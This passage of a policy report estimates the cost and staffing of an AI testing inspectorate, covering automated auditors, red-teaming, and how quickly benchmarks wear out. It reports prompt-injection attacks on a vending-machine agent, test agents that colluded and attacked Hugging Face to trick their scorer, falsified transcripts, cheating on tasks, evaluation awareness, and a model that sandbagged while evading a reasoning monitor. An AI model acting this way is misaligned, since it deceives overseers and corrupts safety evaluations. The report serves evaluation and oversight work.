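The researchers don't give the cost of the runs, but the saving in labour was large. Reading 2,100 transcripts at an assumed five minutes each would take 175 hours, or about $26,000 at $150 an hour. Bowman's two hours would cost $300 at the same rate, though few people have as much practice. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made the test easier. But the two harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Petri's scores alone would have been enough to tell all three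 saboteurs from those Claude models.

Agents have done less well at deeper investigations. In 2025 Anthropic asked an agent to find the secret goal of a specially trained model, a challenge it had earlier set for teams of human researchers. The agent succeeded in 13% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same challenge while developing the agent, so these rates may overstate its ability.

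Another of these agents searched for any kind of worrying behavior and found seven of the ten that researchers had planted. A person still had to review the many transcripts it produced. Because the test included only ten planted behaviors, the agent's true detection rate could be anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

Better tools do not always help an automated testing agent. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, covering 14 kinds of hidden behavior, on which researchers can try out such agents. In its experiments, some tools pointed to the right answer but the agent did not use them well. An inspectorate would need staff time to test each combination of agent and tools before relying on it.

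Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, measures how often a model shows a behavior that researchers have already chosen. Preparing tests of four behaviors for 16 models took only a few days (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). The tests produced 19,200 transcripts, which would take a person 1,600 hours to score at five minutes each.

People still had to describe each behavior precisely, read sample transcripts and adjust the settings until the tests captured what they meant. They also scored 40 transcripts by hand to check the automatic scores. The best model for scoring ranked the transcripts much as the researchers had, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The next best reached 0.75.

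In another check, Bloom could tell altered models from ordinary ones for nine of ten planted quirks. The exception was self-promotion. Researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so Bloom had no difference to detect. Without the transcripts, this result would have looked like a failure of the test.

Petri and Bloom examine a model's behavioral tendencies rather than its capabilities. Capability tests are often easier to score automatically because they have a clearer sign of success.

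### Raising a model's score

Elicitation can greatly change a model's score. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite a set of hacking puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored up to 40% before another team raised the score to 92% in five weeks. For one person working full time, that would be 200 hours, or $30,000. On a different test, simple changes to the agent raised its success rate on one type of software flaw from 5% to 100%.

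Petrov and Volkov, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, tried getting outsiders to do this work. In March 2025 they held a contest in which seven AI agents and hundreds of human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 security puzzles, with $7,500 in prizes for the AI teams. Four of the agents solved 19 puzzles. One of the four took its developer 17 hours to design, and another took about 500. A third was Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding agent, to which Palisade had added only a suitable prompt.

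At $150 an hour, one developer's work was worth about $2,600 and the other's about $75,000. The prize money therefore covered only a small part of the labour, and the organisers got the rest free.

The puzzles were too easy to show whether the extra 483 hours had helped. In a harder contest later that month, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles and Claude Code solved five. Palisade had not set up Claude Code to work with outside machines, which about two thirds of the puzzles required. A tester who made the same mistake could badly underestimate a dangerous model's abilities.

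An inspectorate could not count on volunteers for every release. Palisade invited 14 teams to its first contest and only two accepted, although others volunteered without an invitation. An open contest is also unsuitable for an unreleased model, since anyone might enter. A contest would be more useful after release, to check how much the inspectorate's own elicitation had missed.

Large contests also take a lot of work to organise. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, lasted two years and involved more than 100 organisations, according to *SoK* (2026). Its semifinal cut 42 teams to seven and exposed two design problems, including a scoring rule that penalised systems that were good at repairing software but poor at finding its flaws. The organisers changed the rule and held three unscored practice rounds before the final.

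Software can also tune prompts automatically, with uneven results. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared ways of instructing models to grade written answers. On a test of harmful responses, GPT-4.1 with a plain set of grading rules had an average error of about 10% of the scale. An automatic prompt optimiser raised the error to 47%. The optimiser made almost no difference with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

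Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimiser fitted its prompts too closely to artificial practice examples. They studied grading, but the same could happen to an agent that tunes a scaffold on practice tasks unlike the real ones.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents at AI companies completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary would do. An inspectorate could therefore expect agents to tune a scaffold well against automatically scored tasks, but it would still need people to decide whether those tasks resembled a real danger.

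### Automated and human testing of GPT-5.6

OpenAI spent heavily on automated testing and also brought in experts as it prepared GPT-5.6. Most of this work concerned the model's safeguards rather than its capabilities.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, or about 970 chips running nonstop for a month. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses April 2026 rental rates of $1.50 an hour for the weaker A10 chip and $2.50 for the stronger H100. At those rates, the search would have cost $1.05 million to $1.75 million, though OpenAI may pay less for its computing.

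The same money would buy 7,000 to 11,700 hours of expert time at $150 an hour. OpenAI's 400 outside testers spent a little over 5,000 hours on GPT-5.

The best jailbreak from the automated search succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks in OpenAI's first round of testing, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. UK AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but UK AISI expects more testing would reveal similar ones.

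This was not a controlled comparison. UK AISI had better access than a real attacker would, and its experts may have used automated tools of their own. The automated search may also have removed easier weaknesses before the experts looked. But it shows that a small number of skilled people were still needed after more than $1 million of computing.

An automated tester did much better than people at the narrower task of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read. In a copy of an earlier public contest, GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained for this task, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). The model also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to sell expensive goods for 50 cents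 and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is good evidence that Sol can resist GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it can resist a person who tries something new. UK AISI's jailbreaks were a different form of attack, so they do not contradict GPT-Red's results. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red teamers alongside GPT-Red.

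An inspectorate would struggle to build its own GPT-Red. OpenAI has not published the cost, but training it took as much computing as some of the company's largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its main training. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red only internally, to keep it away from attackers.

Experts were also important in testing capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws, so the test could not measure the limit of its abilities. In the expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results were closer to the framework's definition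 of the highest level, which concerns attacks on well-protected real systems.

### What agents do at each step

The table divides the work of a capability evaluation between agents and people, based on what agents did well and badly in these studies.

| Step | Agents can do much of | People still have to |
|---|---|---|
| Access terms | Drafting | Negotiate and accept the terms |
| Test environment | Writing and repairing software | Check the isolation and approve its use |
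| Test suite | Adapting existing tasks and drafting new ones | Choose the abilities to test and confirm that tasks measure them |
| Elicitation | Trying prompts and scaffolds | Judge whether the model could do better |
| Attempts | Starting, watching and restarting runs | Decide when to stop |
| Logs | Reading everything and flagging problems | Confirm the flagged cases and look for missed ones |
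| Scoring | Applying clear rules | Settle doubtful cases and check the automatic scores |
| Report | Drafting text and charts | Decide what the evidence supports and defend it |

Agents save the most time on reading logs, because there are far too many for people to read. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. If each transcript is 20 pages and each page takes a minute to read, one person would need 2,130 hours to read them all, which is more than a full working year.

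Reading the logs can change how a score is interpreted. UK AISI found that several agents gave up on difficult tasks, with about 30% of their messages stating in some form that the task was impossible. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one in every turn.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had similar problems. Errors in the test environment affected about 40% of runs on two of its tests, AssistantBench and CORE-Bench. If every error spoiled the run, testers would need about 1,670 runs to get 1,000 good ones. In more than 60% of failed tasks, the agent's final answer broke the test's explicit instructions. The organisers also removed one scaffold after finding from the logs that it had leaked test data.

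Scores can also be too high. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at more than 270 hours when it counted runs with cheating as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR calculated three estimates, each treating cheating differently, and considered none reliable. UK AISI saw the same model try to cheat in 12% of its cyber tests.

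Reading a sample of logs is an unreliable way to find cheating. If a model cheats in ten of 1,000 runs, someone who reads 50 logs at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no cheating. CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare cheating and that reading every log by hand can take too long. It built an AI tool to search its logs, and people then checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

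Automated scoring can also save money. In the RAND study, GPT-4.1 graded student essays and biology answers at least as accurately as non-experts, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. But only three people graded the essays, and the advantage on biology was not statistically significant in the strictest analysis. The study did not show that a model can replace an expert, and Dev and colleagues recommend checking automated graders against subject experts before using them.

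Such checks would still take much less expert time than having experts grade everything. In Amazon's trial of weapons planning, graders spent an estimated 2,800 to 4,300 hours. If automated graders did most of the grading and experts checked a tenth of it, the experts would need 280 to 430 hours. That would be enough only if the automated grades in the sample proved reliable.

### How much automation can save

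Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the limit on how much automation can speed up a job. If agents do a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*). Suppose agents do 80% of the 2,000-hour evaluation from the earlier example. If they work ten times as fast as people, the speedup is 3.6-fold, and if they work a hundred times as fast, it is 4.8-fold. It can never exceed fivefold, because people still have to do the other 400 hours.

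These figures leave out the time people spend supervising the agents. The next table shows the human hours left in a 2,000-hour evaluation if checking the agents' work takes people 0%, 10% or 25% of the time they would have needed to do it themselves.

| Share of work given to agents | No checking | Checking takes 10% as long | Checking takes 25% as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 hours | 1,100 hours | 1,250 hours |
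| 80% | 400 hours | 560 hours | 800 hours |
| 90% | 200 hours | 380 hours | 650 hours |
| 95% | 100 hours | 290 hours | 575 hours |

When agents do 80% of the work, a five-day test needs ten people if nobody checks the agents' work, 14 if checking takes a tenth as long as the work itself, and 20 if it takes a quarter as long. As agents take on more of the work, checking comes to take up most of the human hours. Raising the agents' share from 80% to 95% cuts human hours by three quarters if nobody checks, but by only 28% if checking takes a quarter as long as the work.

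The law also assumes that the job stays the same size. In practice, an inspectorate would probably use cheap agents to run more tests, as Apollo did with its 30,000 runs in three days, so people would have more results to check.

### The cost of supervising agents

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the best public example of a few people supervising many agents. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents that joined seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it.

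A fault in the test helped cause the attack. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the way the task demands. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found each other in the process. Checking that every task can be solved takes experts a long time, but skipping the check proved dangerous.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each transcript contained 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one. Reading them all would take 130,000 hours, or a year's work for 74 full-time staff. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents used about $400,000 worth of computing.

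Assuming eight-hour days, the three people spent 144 hours on site, which would cost $21,600 at $150 an hour. Even if all three had worked full time for the four weeks from their first visit to publication, their 480 hours would have cost $72,000. The computing therefore cost at least five times as much as the people who supervised it. In ordinary test runs, by contrast, experts usually cost more than inference.

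The agents made the inquiry possible in the time available, but the investigators could not check the agents' work properly. The agents wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

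A thorough check would have taken far more time. Reading just 1% of the transcripts in full would have taken 1,300 hours, nine times the investigators' time on site. An inspectorate could concentrate on the passages that supported its main findings, but it would then depend on the agents to detect everything else.

The logs were not completely reliable. The agents under test wrongly assumed that the scoring software would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to falsify them. METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of the commands an agent had run. The cases it found were small and obvious. It saw no sign of wider tampering but could not rule it out. An inspectorate would need to keep its own record of what happened on its machines, stored where the model under test could not access it.

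### Testers built by the companies under inspection

METR used a model from the company it was investigating, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The agents reading the transcripts often accepted the attackers' point of view. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

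METR also depended on OpenAI's help. OpenAI provided the computing for free, raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off cyber safeguards that were interfering with the analysis. OpenAI cooperated fully, but a company that wanted to hinder an inquiry could have refused any of these requests. An inspectorate would need a right to this access in its founding agreement, and enough money to pay for its own computing.

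Relying on a company's software is less of a problem if other people can inspect and change it. Anthropic released Petri openly, and a newer version is a joint project of Meridian Labs and UK AISI's red team, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The newer version includes more than 170 starting instructions. An inspectorate could use the same software with its own secret instructions to prevent developers from training their models to pass.

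The model that runs the software is harder to trust. Even without any dishonesty, the choice of model affects the result. In one of the Bloom tests, GPT-5 as the tester barely brought out a planted quirk. The altered and ordinary models' scores differed by about one point on a ten-point scale, compared with about six when other models did the testing. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues also found that GPT-5 gave much less consistent scores than Claude models when grading the same transcript repeatedly. They had refined their instructions using Claude models, which may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage.

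An inspectorate can safely let a company's model search for problems, because people can confirm each problem it reports by reading the transcript or repeating the attack. The inspectorate should be much more careful when the model finds nothing. To learn how often the model misses problems, staff would have to plant some and see whether it found them. Even if it found 30 out of 30, its true miss rate could be as high as 10%, at the 95% confidence level. The planted problems might also be easier to find than real ones.

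Using testers from two or more developers would reduce the risk that a model protects its developer's products, but it would also raise the computing bill. Repeating METR's analysis with a second model at the same price would have cost another $400,000, more than five times the value of the investigators' time. Companies might object to a rival's model reading transcripts from their unreleased systems, unless the inspectorate could run that model on its own machines. An open-weight model would avoid this problem, but it would probably be weaker than the model under test and would miss more.

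## How long tests last and what it takes to replace them

Automated testers can take over much of the work of running tests, but people still have to build new ones when models become too capable for the old ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues in its plan for expanding CAISI that test suites "can run for many years before needing major updates". If so, the government could hire engineers early to build the suites and later move them to other work, such as running evaluations. But recent tests have mostly become outdated much sooner, and if that continues, an inspectorate would need permanent test builders.

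### How quickly recent tests wore out

OpenAI used to measure its models' hacking skills with challenges in which the model breaks into a program or machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Most of these became too easy, so for GPT-5.6 OpenAI switched to 63 harder ones that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, seldom solved even with a lot of computing power. In July GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of them, and in September OpenAI retired the new set too.

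OpenAI also replaced two tests of AI research skills in July. Monorepo-Bench, in which models change a large body of code, was close to saturation. Some problems in the other test, OPQA, were impossible to solve under test conditions, which made its scores hard to interpret.

Public tests have had similar trouble. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test it had released in August 2024, had lost its value. According to Epoch AI, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the scoring checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

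METR released its expanded software suite in January 2026 and already described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for the period to February. The results were also becoming less certain. Lee reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less.

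IFP's expectation fits an earlier period better. MMLU, a 2020 test of general knowledge, stayed useful for about four years. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and they can't do much better because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

| Test | In use from | What went wrong | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | Leading models' scores bunched together from 2024 | about 4 years |
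| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Leaked problems and faulty scoring, February 2026 | 18 months |
| METR's expanded suite | January 2026 | No robust result for GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's 63 hacking challenges | February 2026 at the earliest | GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7%, July 2026 | at most 5 months |

A test can also stop distinguishing between models at scores far below 100%. OpenAI's main models since GPT-5 have all scored between 50 and 58 on HealthBench, and the company believes that the remaining differences are close to noise. On a newer version for clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost nine points higher than GPT-5.5. Inspectors who used only the older test could have concluded that models had stopped improving at medicine. The same limit may help explain why extra computing did not raise HealthBench scores in UK AISI's experiments.

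OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra allow a rough estimate of how long a test lasts. In July the company ran 18 tests to judge GPT-5.6's abilities in biology, cyberattack and AI research. Eight weeks later, when it assessed Astra, it had retired five of those tests and was considering retiring two more, and Astra had a perfect score on another. It had also added six tests. At five retirements every eight weeks, OpenAI would retire all 18 in about 29 weeks, or 6.6 months. Counting the other three tests as retired too shortens this to about four months. An inspectorate that tested ten models a year would therefore be able to use each test on three to six models.

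Eight weeks is a short period, and it included an unusually large jump in ability. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Some of that rise may come from two settings OpenAI changed when it ran Astra. OpenAI also retired some tests for reasons other than saturation.

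Other tests have held up better. Astra scored 41% on a test of repairing faulty laboratory procedures, below the expert mark of 54%. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra all scored about 0.53 on predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly, below OpenAI's warning level of 0.60. Humanity's Last Exam dates from early 2025, and the best score OpenAI listed for it in September was 65%. An inspectorate could follow IFP's plan for tests like these and keep a permanent team for hacking and software.

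IFP's position is also stronger if an inspectorate only needs to know whether a model has crossed a fixed danger level. A test that the best models pass easily can still show that a weaker model is below that level. The retired hacking challenges tested for the second-highest level in OpenAI's framework, and they stopped being useful for its best models because those models had crossed it. But once models cross one level, the inspectorate would need a test for the next, which is usually harder to build.

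### Getting more use from an old test

Testers can sometimes keep a test useful for longer by scoring it more strictly. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of tasks within four attempts but 88.0% on the first. A better model has more room to improve on the first-attempt score.

METR describes measures that remain useful when models score near the maximum. One is the failure rate on a logarithmic scale, where a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts counts as ten times as reliable as one that fails once in 100. Testers would need a thousand or more attempts to tell these two models apart. Another is the cost of having a person reach a given score, divided by the cost of having the model reach it. This ratio still works when the model beats people at every level of spending.

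These measures show when a known ability has become cheaper or more reliable, but they can't reveal an ability that the test never required. Limiting the model's effort doesn't always help either, since Astra got its perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried.

### Leaked answers

On one of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI suspects that the model's exposure to old flaws inflated its perfect score.

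OpenAI built another version of the test from software flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. It reported that Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The new flaws may be harder and the scoring may differ, so leaked answers may not explain the whole drop from 100%. To update a test this way, security experts have to collect recent flaws, set up the vulnerable software and confirm that an attack is possible. They have to repeat this work once a model's training data covers the months when those flaws were disclosed.

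Test software can also give away hints. In one biology test, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test software contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI found this by analysing transcripts and retired the test partly because of it. Renaming the setting would take minutes once someone had noticed the problem.

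### Cheating

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task, the model's trial submissions included code that exposed the hidden checks. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's three estimates of the model's time horizon were far apart.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
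|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the suite can reliably measure |

METR could not rely on any of these figures, so it used the long-term trend and test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. An inspectorate in that position would be relying on the company it was supposed to check.

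To repair such a test, experts have to read the suspicious attempts, decide which ones broke the rules, close the loopholes and run the tasks again. If 100 attempts needed two hours each, the reading alone would cost $30,000 at $150 an hour. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the team may have to rewrite the instructions too. The repair may not last. OpenAI says that when UK AISI gave models machine-learning tasks with impossible targets, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected.

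### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and one remedy is to make the test more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had the model Astra continue from there. A second model simulated the responses of the software tools. A third model then compared real and simulated versions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

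Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. UK AISI also found that Astra sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in its simulated networks. Removing such mistakes requires people who know what a real company's systems look like. METR is considering highly realistic simulations but is unsure whether they are feasible.

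An inspectorate would have no real conversations of its own. It could require developers to supply some, but it would have to protect users' privacy and make sure the developers had not picked easy ones.

### Deliberate underperformance

A dangerous model could also pass an inspection by doing badly on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can do this undetected when testers push it to evade monitoring. In one experiment, OpenAI told the model to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate errors on a set of coding tasks.

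Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it underperforms without being told to. Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly and saw no drop in accuracy. But OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities.

Writing better questions would not solve this problem, but experts could train the model further on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, or look for odd gaps between related skills. The first method requires the model's weights or a training service from the developer, and both methods require specialists who understand how models learn as well as the field being tested.

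Refusals can hide a model's ability. On a test of practical knowledge about biological weapons, Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as right. The expert mark of 80% lies between the two, so testers could determine whether Astra reaches it only by testing a version that does not refuse.

### What new tasks cost

Few organisations publish what they pay for tasks, but descriptions of the work allow some estimates. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used, with three questions about each. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more answered them to provide a human baseline. If each procedure and its questions took eight hours to write and four to review, and each of the 12 spent 40 hours answering, the work would take about 1,100 hours. At $150 an hour, it would cost about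 $166,000, or nearly $1,100 for each of the 156 questions.

This agrees well with METR's estimate that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create, which is about $1,200 for each of its 322 questions.

Long software tasks cost more. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, not counting the cost of designing the task. A simulated company network is probably the most expensive single item, at about $200,000 if three specialists took three months to build and check it.

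The bounties that companies pay outsiders for finding software flaws suggest what new material for cyber tests is worth. SEC-Bench Pro uses 183 real flaws in two browser components, and the public bounties for the flaws in one component alone total $1.5 million, according to OpenAI. Test builders can use published flaws for free, but models may have seen them. An inspectorate that wanted secret flaws would have to find them itself or buy them in competition with software makers and criminals. It would then have to decide how long to keep a dangerous flaw secret before warning the software's maker.

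Some of the best new biology tests depend on unpublished experiments. For Astra, OpenAI obtained measurements of 411 variants of a human protein, data on how bat coronaviruses enter cells, and a 30-day record of viruses and bacterial DNA evolving together. The company has not disclosed what it paid. An inspectorate might get such data cheaply from universities, but the researchers would have to delay publishing it while the test was in use.

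Developers also have test material that outsiders lack. One of OpenAI's AI research tests consists of 41 real bugs that took its researchers hours or days to fix. The company got these tasks as a by-product of its work. An inspectorate would have to invent similar ones or ask developers for theirs, and a developer that supplied the tasks would already know the answers.

### What short lives add to each evaluation

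At the estimates above, $2 million would buy a suite of about 1,700 expert-written questions or ten simulated networks, though most inspectorates would want a mixture. The table divides this cost by the number of models tested with the suite, assuming ten a year.

| Life of the suite | Models served | Suite cost per evaluation | Suite cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3 | $667,000 | $6.7 million |
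| 6.6 months | 5.5 | $364,000 | $3.6 million |
| 1 year | 10 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| 5 years | 50 | $40,000 | $0.4 million |

If test suites last for years, as IFP says, building them adds less to the cost of each evaluation than the $75,000 of expert work in the earlier worked example, but if they last 6.6 months, it adds almost five times that amount. If the $2 million for a suite all went on staff at $150 an hour, building one would take 13,300 hours, or 7.6 person-years. Replacing it every 6.6 months would take about 14 full-time staff.

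An inspectorate could spend less by replacing only some of its tasks at each revision. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI revised MLE-bench by keeping the most informative competitions and adding others from 2025 and 2026. Keeping half the tasks each time would cut the yearly cost by about half. However, the tasks most likely to need replacing are those on which models are improving fastest, and their replacements have to be harder.

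### Tests written by AI

The best argument against these figures is that AI can write and check tests too. As models improve, they make tests obsolete faster, but they also get better at writing new ones. They don't have to meet a very high standard to match people, since MMLU contains errors and OPQA contains unsolvable problems.

AI already does some of this work. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to harmful requests with attacks written by other models, half of them from an attacker not used in Astra's training. It also used an agent to repair SEC-Bench Pro, whose original scoring software could not reliably detect whether an attack had used the intended flaw. The agent read the model's work and checked whether fixing that flaw would stop the attack. OpenAI shared the improvement with the test's maintainers.

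These examples suggest that AI-written tests work best when a machine can check the result. A machine can check whether an attack ran forbidden code, for instance, so a person need not trust the agent that wrote the task. Experts still have to check that the task resembles a real danger, but this takes much less time than building the task from scratch.

In biology, relying on AI for the answers to test questions is also risky. One of OpenAI's tests asked models to design DNA that certain proteins would bind to, and another AI model, BPNet, predicted how well each design would work. OpenAI retired the test partly because a high score might mean only that a model had learned to copy BPNet's mistakes. It now prefers tests with laboratory results. Agents can write thousands of plausible biology questions, but checking the answers to new ones requires an experiment.

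Automatic scoring can mislead in other fields too. In one test of whether a monitor could tell when a model was asking for needless confirmation, Astra seemed slightly easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's staff read the cases and found that most of the monitor's errors arose because it and the scoring model used different standards for what counted as needless confirmation.

None of this evidence measures how often experts would accept an AI-written task as a valid test of a dangerous ability. An inspectorate could find out by mixing AI-written and human-written tasks and having experts judge them without knowing which were which. At one hour per task, having two experts judge each of 200 tasks would cost $60,000.

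Automation could save a lot of money. Suppose agents do 80% of the work on a $2 million suite, and people check that work in a quarter of the time they would have needed to do it themselves. The human cost falls to $800,000. If the suite still serves ten models, the cost per evaluation falls from $200,000 to $80,000. But if better models also cut the suite's life to three evaluations, the cost per evaluation rises to $267,000, which is more than it was for the suite built by people. Under these assumptions, automation saves money only if the suite serves more than four models.

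### Fair tests that nobody has seen

States will want to examine a test before they let it block one of their companies' models. But a state that sees the tasks could give them to its developers, who could train their models to pass. A national institute can keep its tests secret more easily because it answers to only one government.

Full review would also be expensive. If one expert from each of ten states spent half an hour on each of 1,000 tasks, the review would take 5,000 hours and cost $750,000. Reviewing a random sample of 50 tasks instead would cost $37,500 and keep the other 950 secret. States could agree on the rules for writing tasks and use the sample to check that the inspectorate had followed them.

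States could also supply the tasks. Suppose ten states contribute 100 each, and the inspectorate draws 100 of the 1,000 at random for each evaluation. If one state had given all its tasks to its own developer, about ten of the 100 would be compromised, which could raise the score by about ten percentage points. Inspectors could compare the model's score on that state's tasks with its score on the rest, but ten tasks would reveal only a large difference.

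The tasks would not stay secret for long once testing began. After ten evaluations, about 65% of the 1,000 tasks would have been used at least once. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can see every task it receives. OpenAI offers some customers an arrangement under which it keeps none of their data, but other states might not accept a company's promise. An inspectorate that ran the models on its own machines would avoid this problem, but it would have to guard the weights.

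Because tests lose most of their value quickly, the inspectorate could publish old tasks soon after retiring them, and states could then check whether past results had been fair. Before using a test, the inspectorate could also publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the test files that changes if anyone edits them, to prove later that it had not altered the test. A developer whose model had just failed would probably not want to wait months for publication, so a small panel of security-cleared experts from several states could examine the disputed tasks at once.

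Some tasks would have to stay secret even after they were retired. OpenAI does not publish its detailed scenarios for biological attacks because they might help an attacker, although it shares them with selected outside experts. An international body would have to decide which states' experts could see such material, and some states would have to accept results from tests that their own experts had never read.

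The states would also need to agree on what score counts as dangerous. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for its new biology tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes the choice as difficult. At the IAEA's pace, negotiating each threshold would take longer than most tests last, so states would do better to agree on a method for setting thresholds. They should also set the threshold for each test before anyone runs it, because once the scores are known, each government can work out which threshold would favour its own companies.

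## Estimated headcount and budget for an inspectorate

Most published estimates of the cost of testing frontier models are for a larger version of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would serve only one government. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that a limited version would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The limited version would run core tests for weapons, cyberattacks and hidden backdoors in foreign models, but could do little work with industry or other countries. The US government has requested $27 million for 2027, which is close to the estimate for the limited version.

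### Staff in the published plans

IFP divides the work of the equipped version into four parts and assumes an all-in cost of about $350,000 per person. Dividing each part's cost by that figure gives its implied headcount.

| Work | Yearly cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
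| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Total (after rounding) | $52.0 million | 149 |

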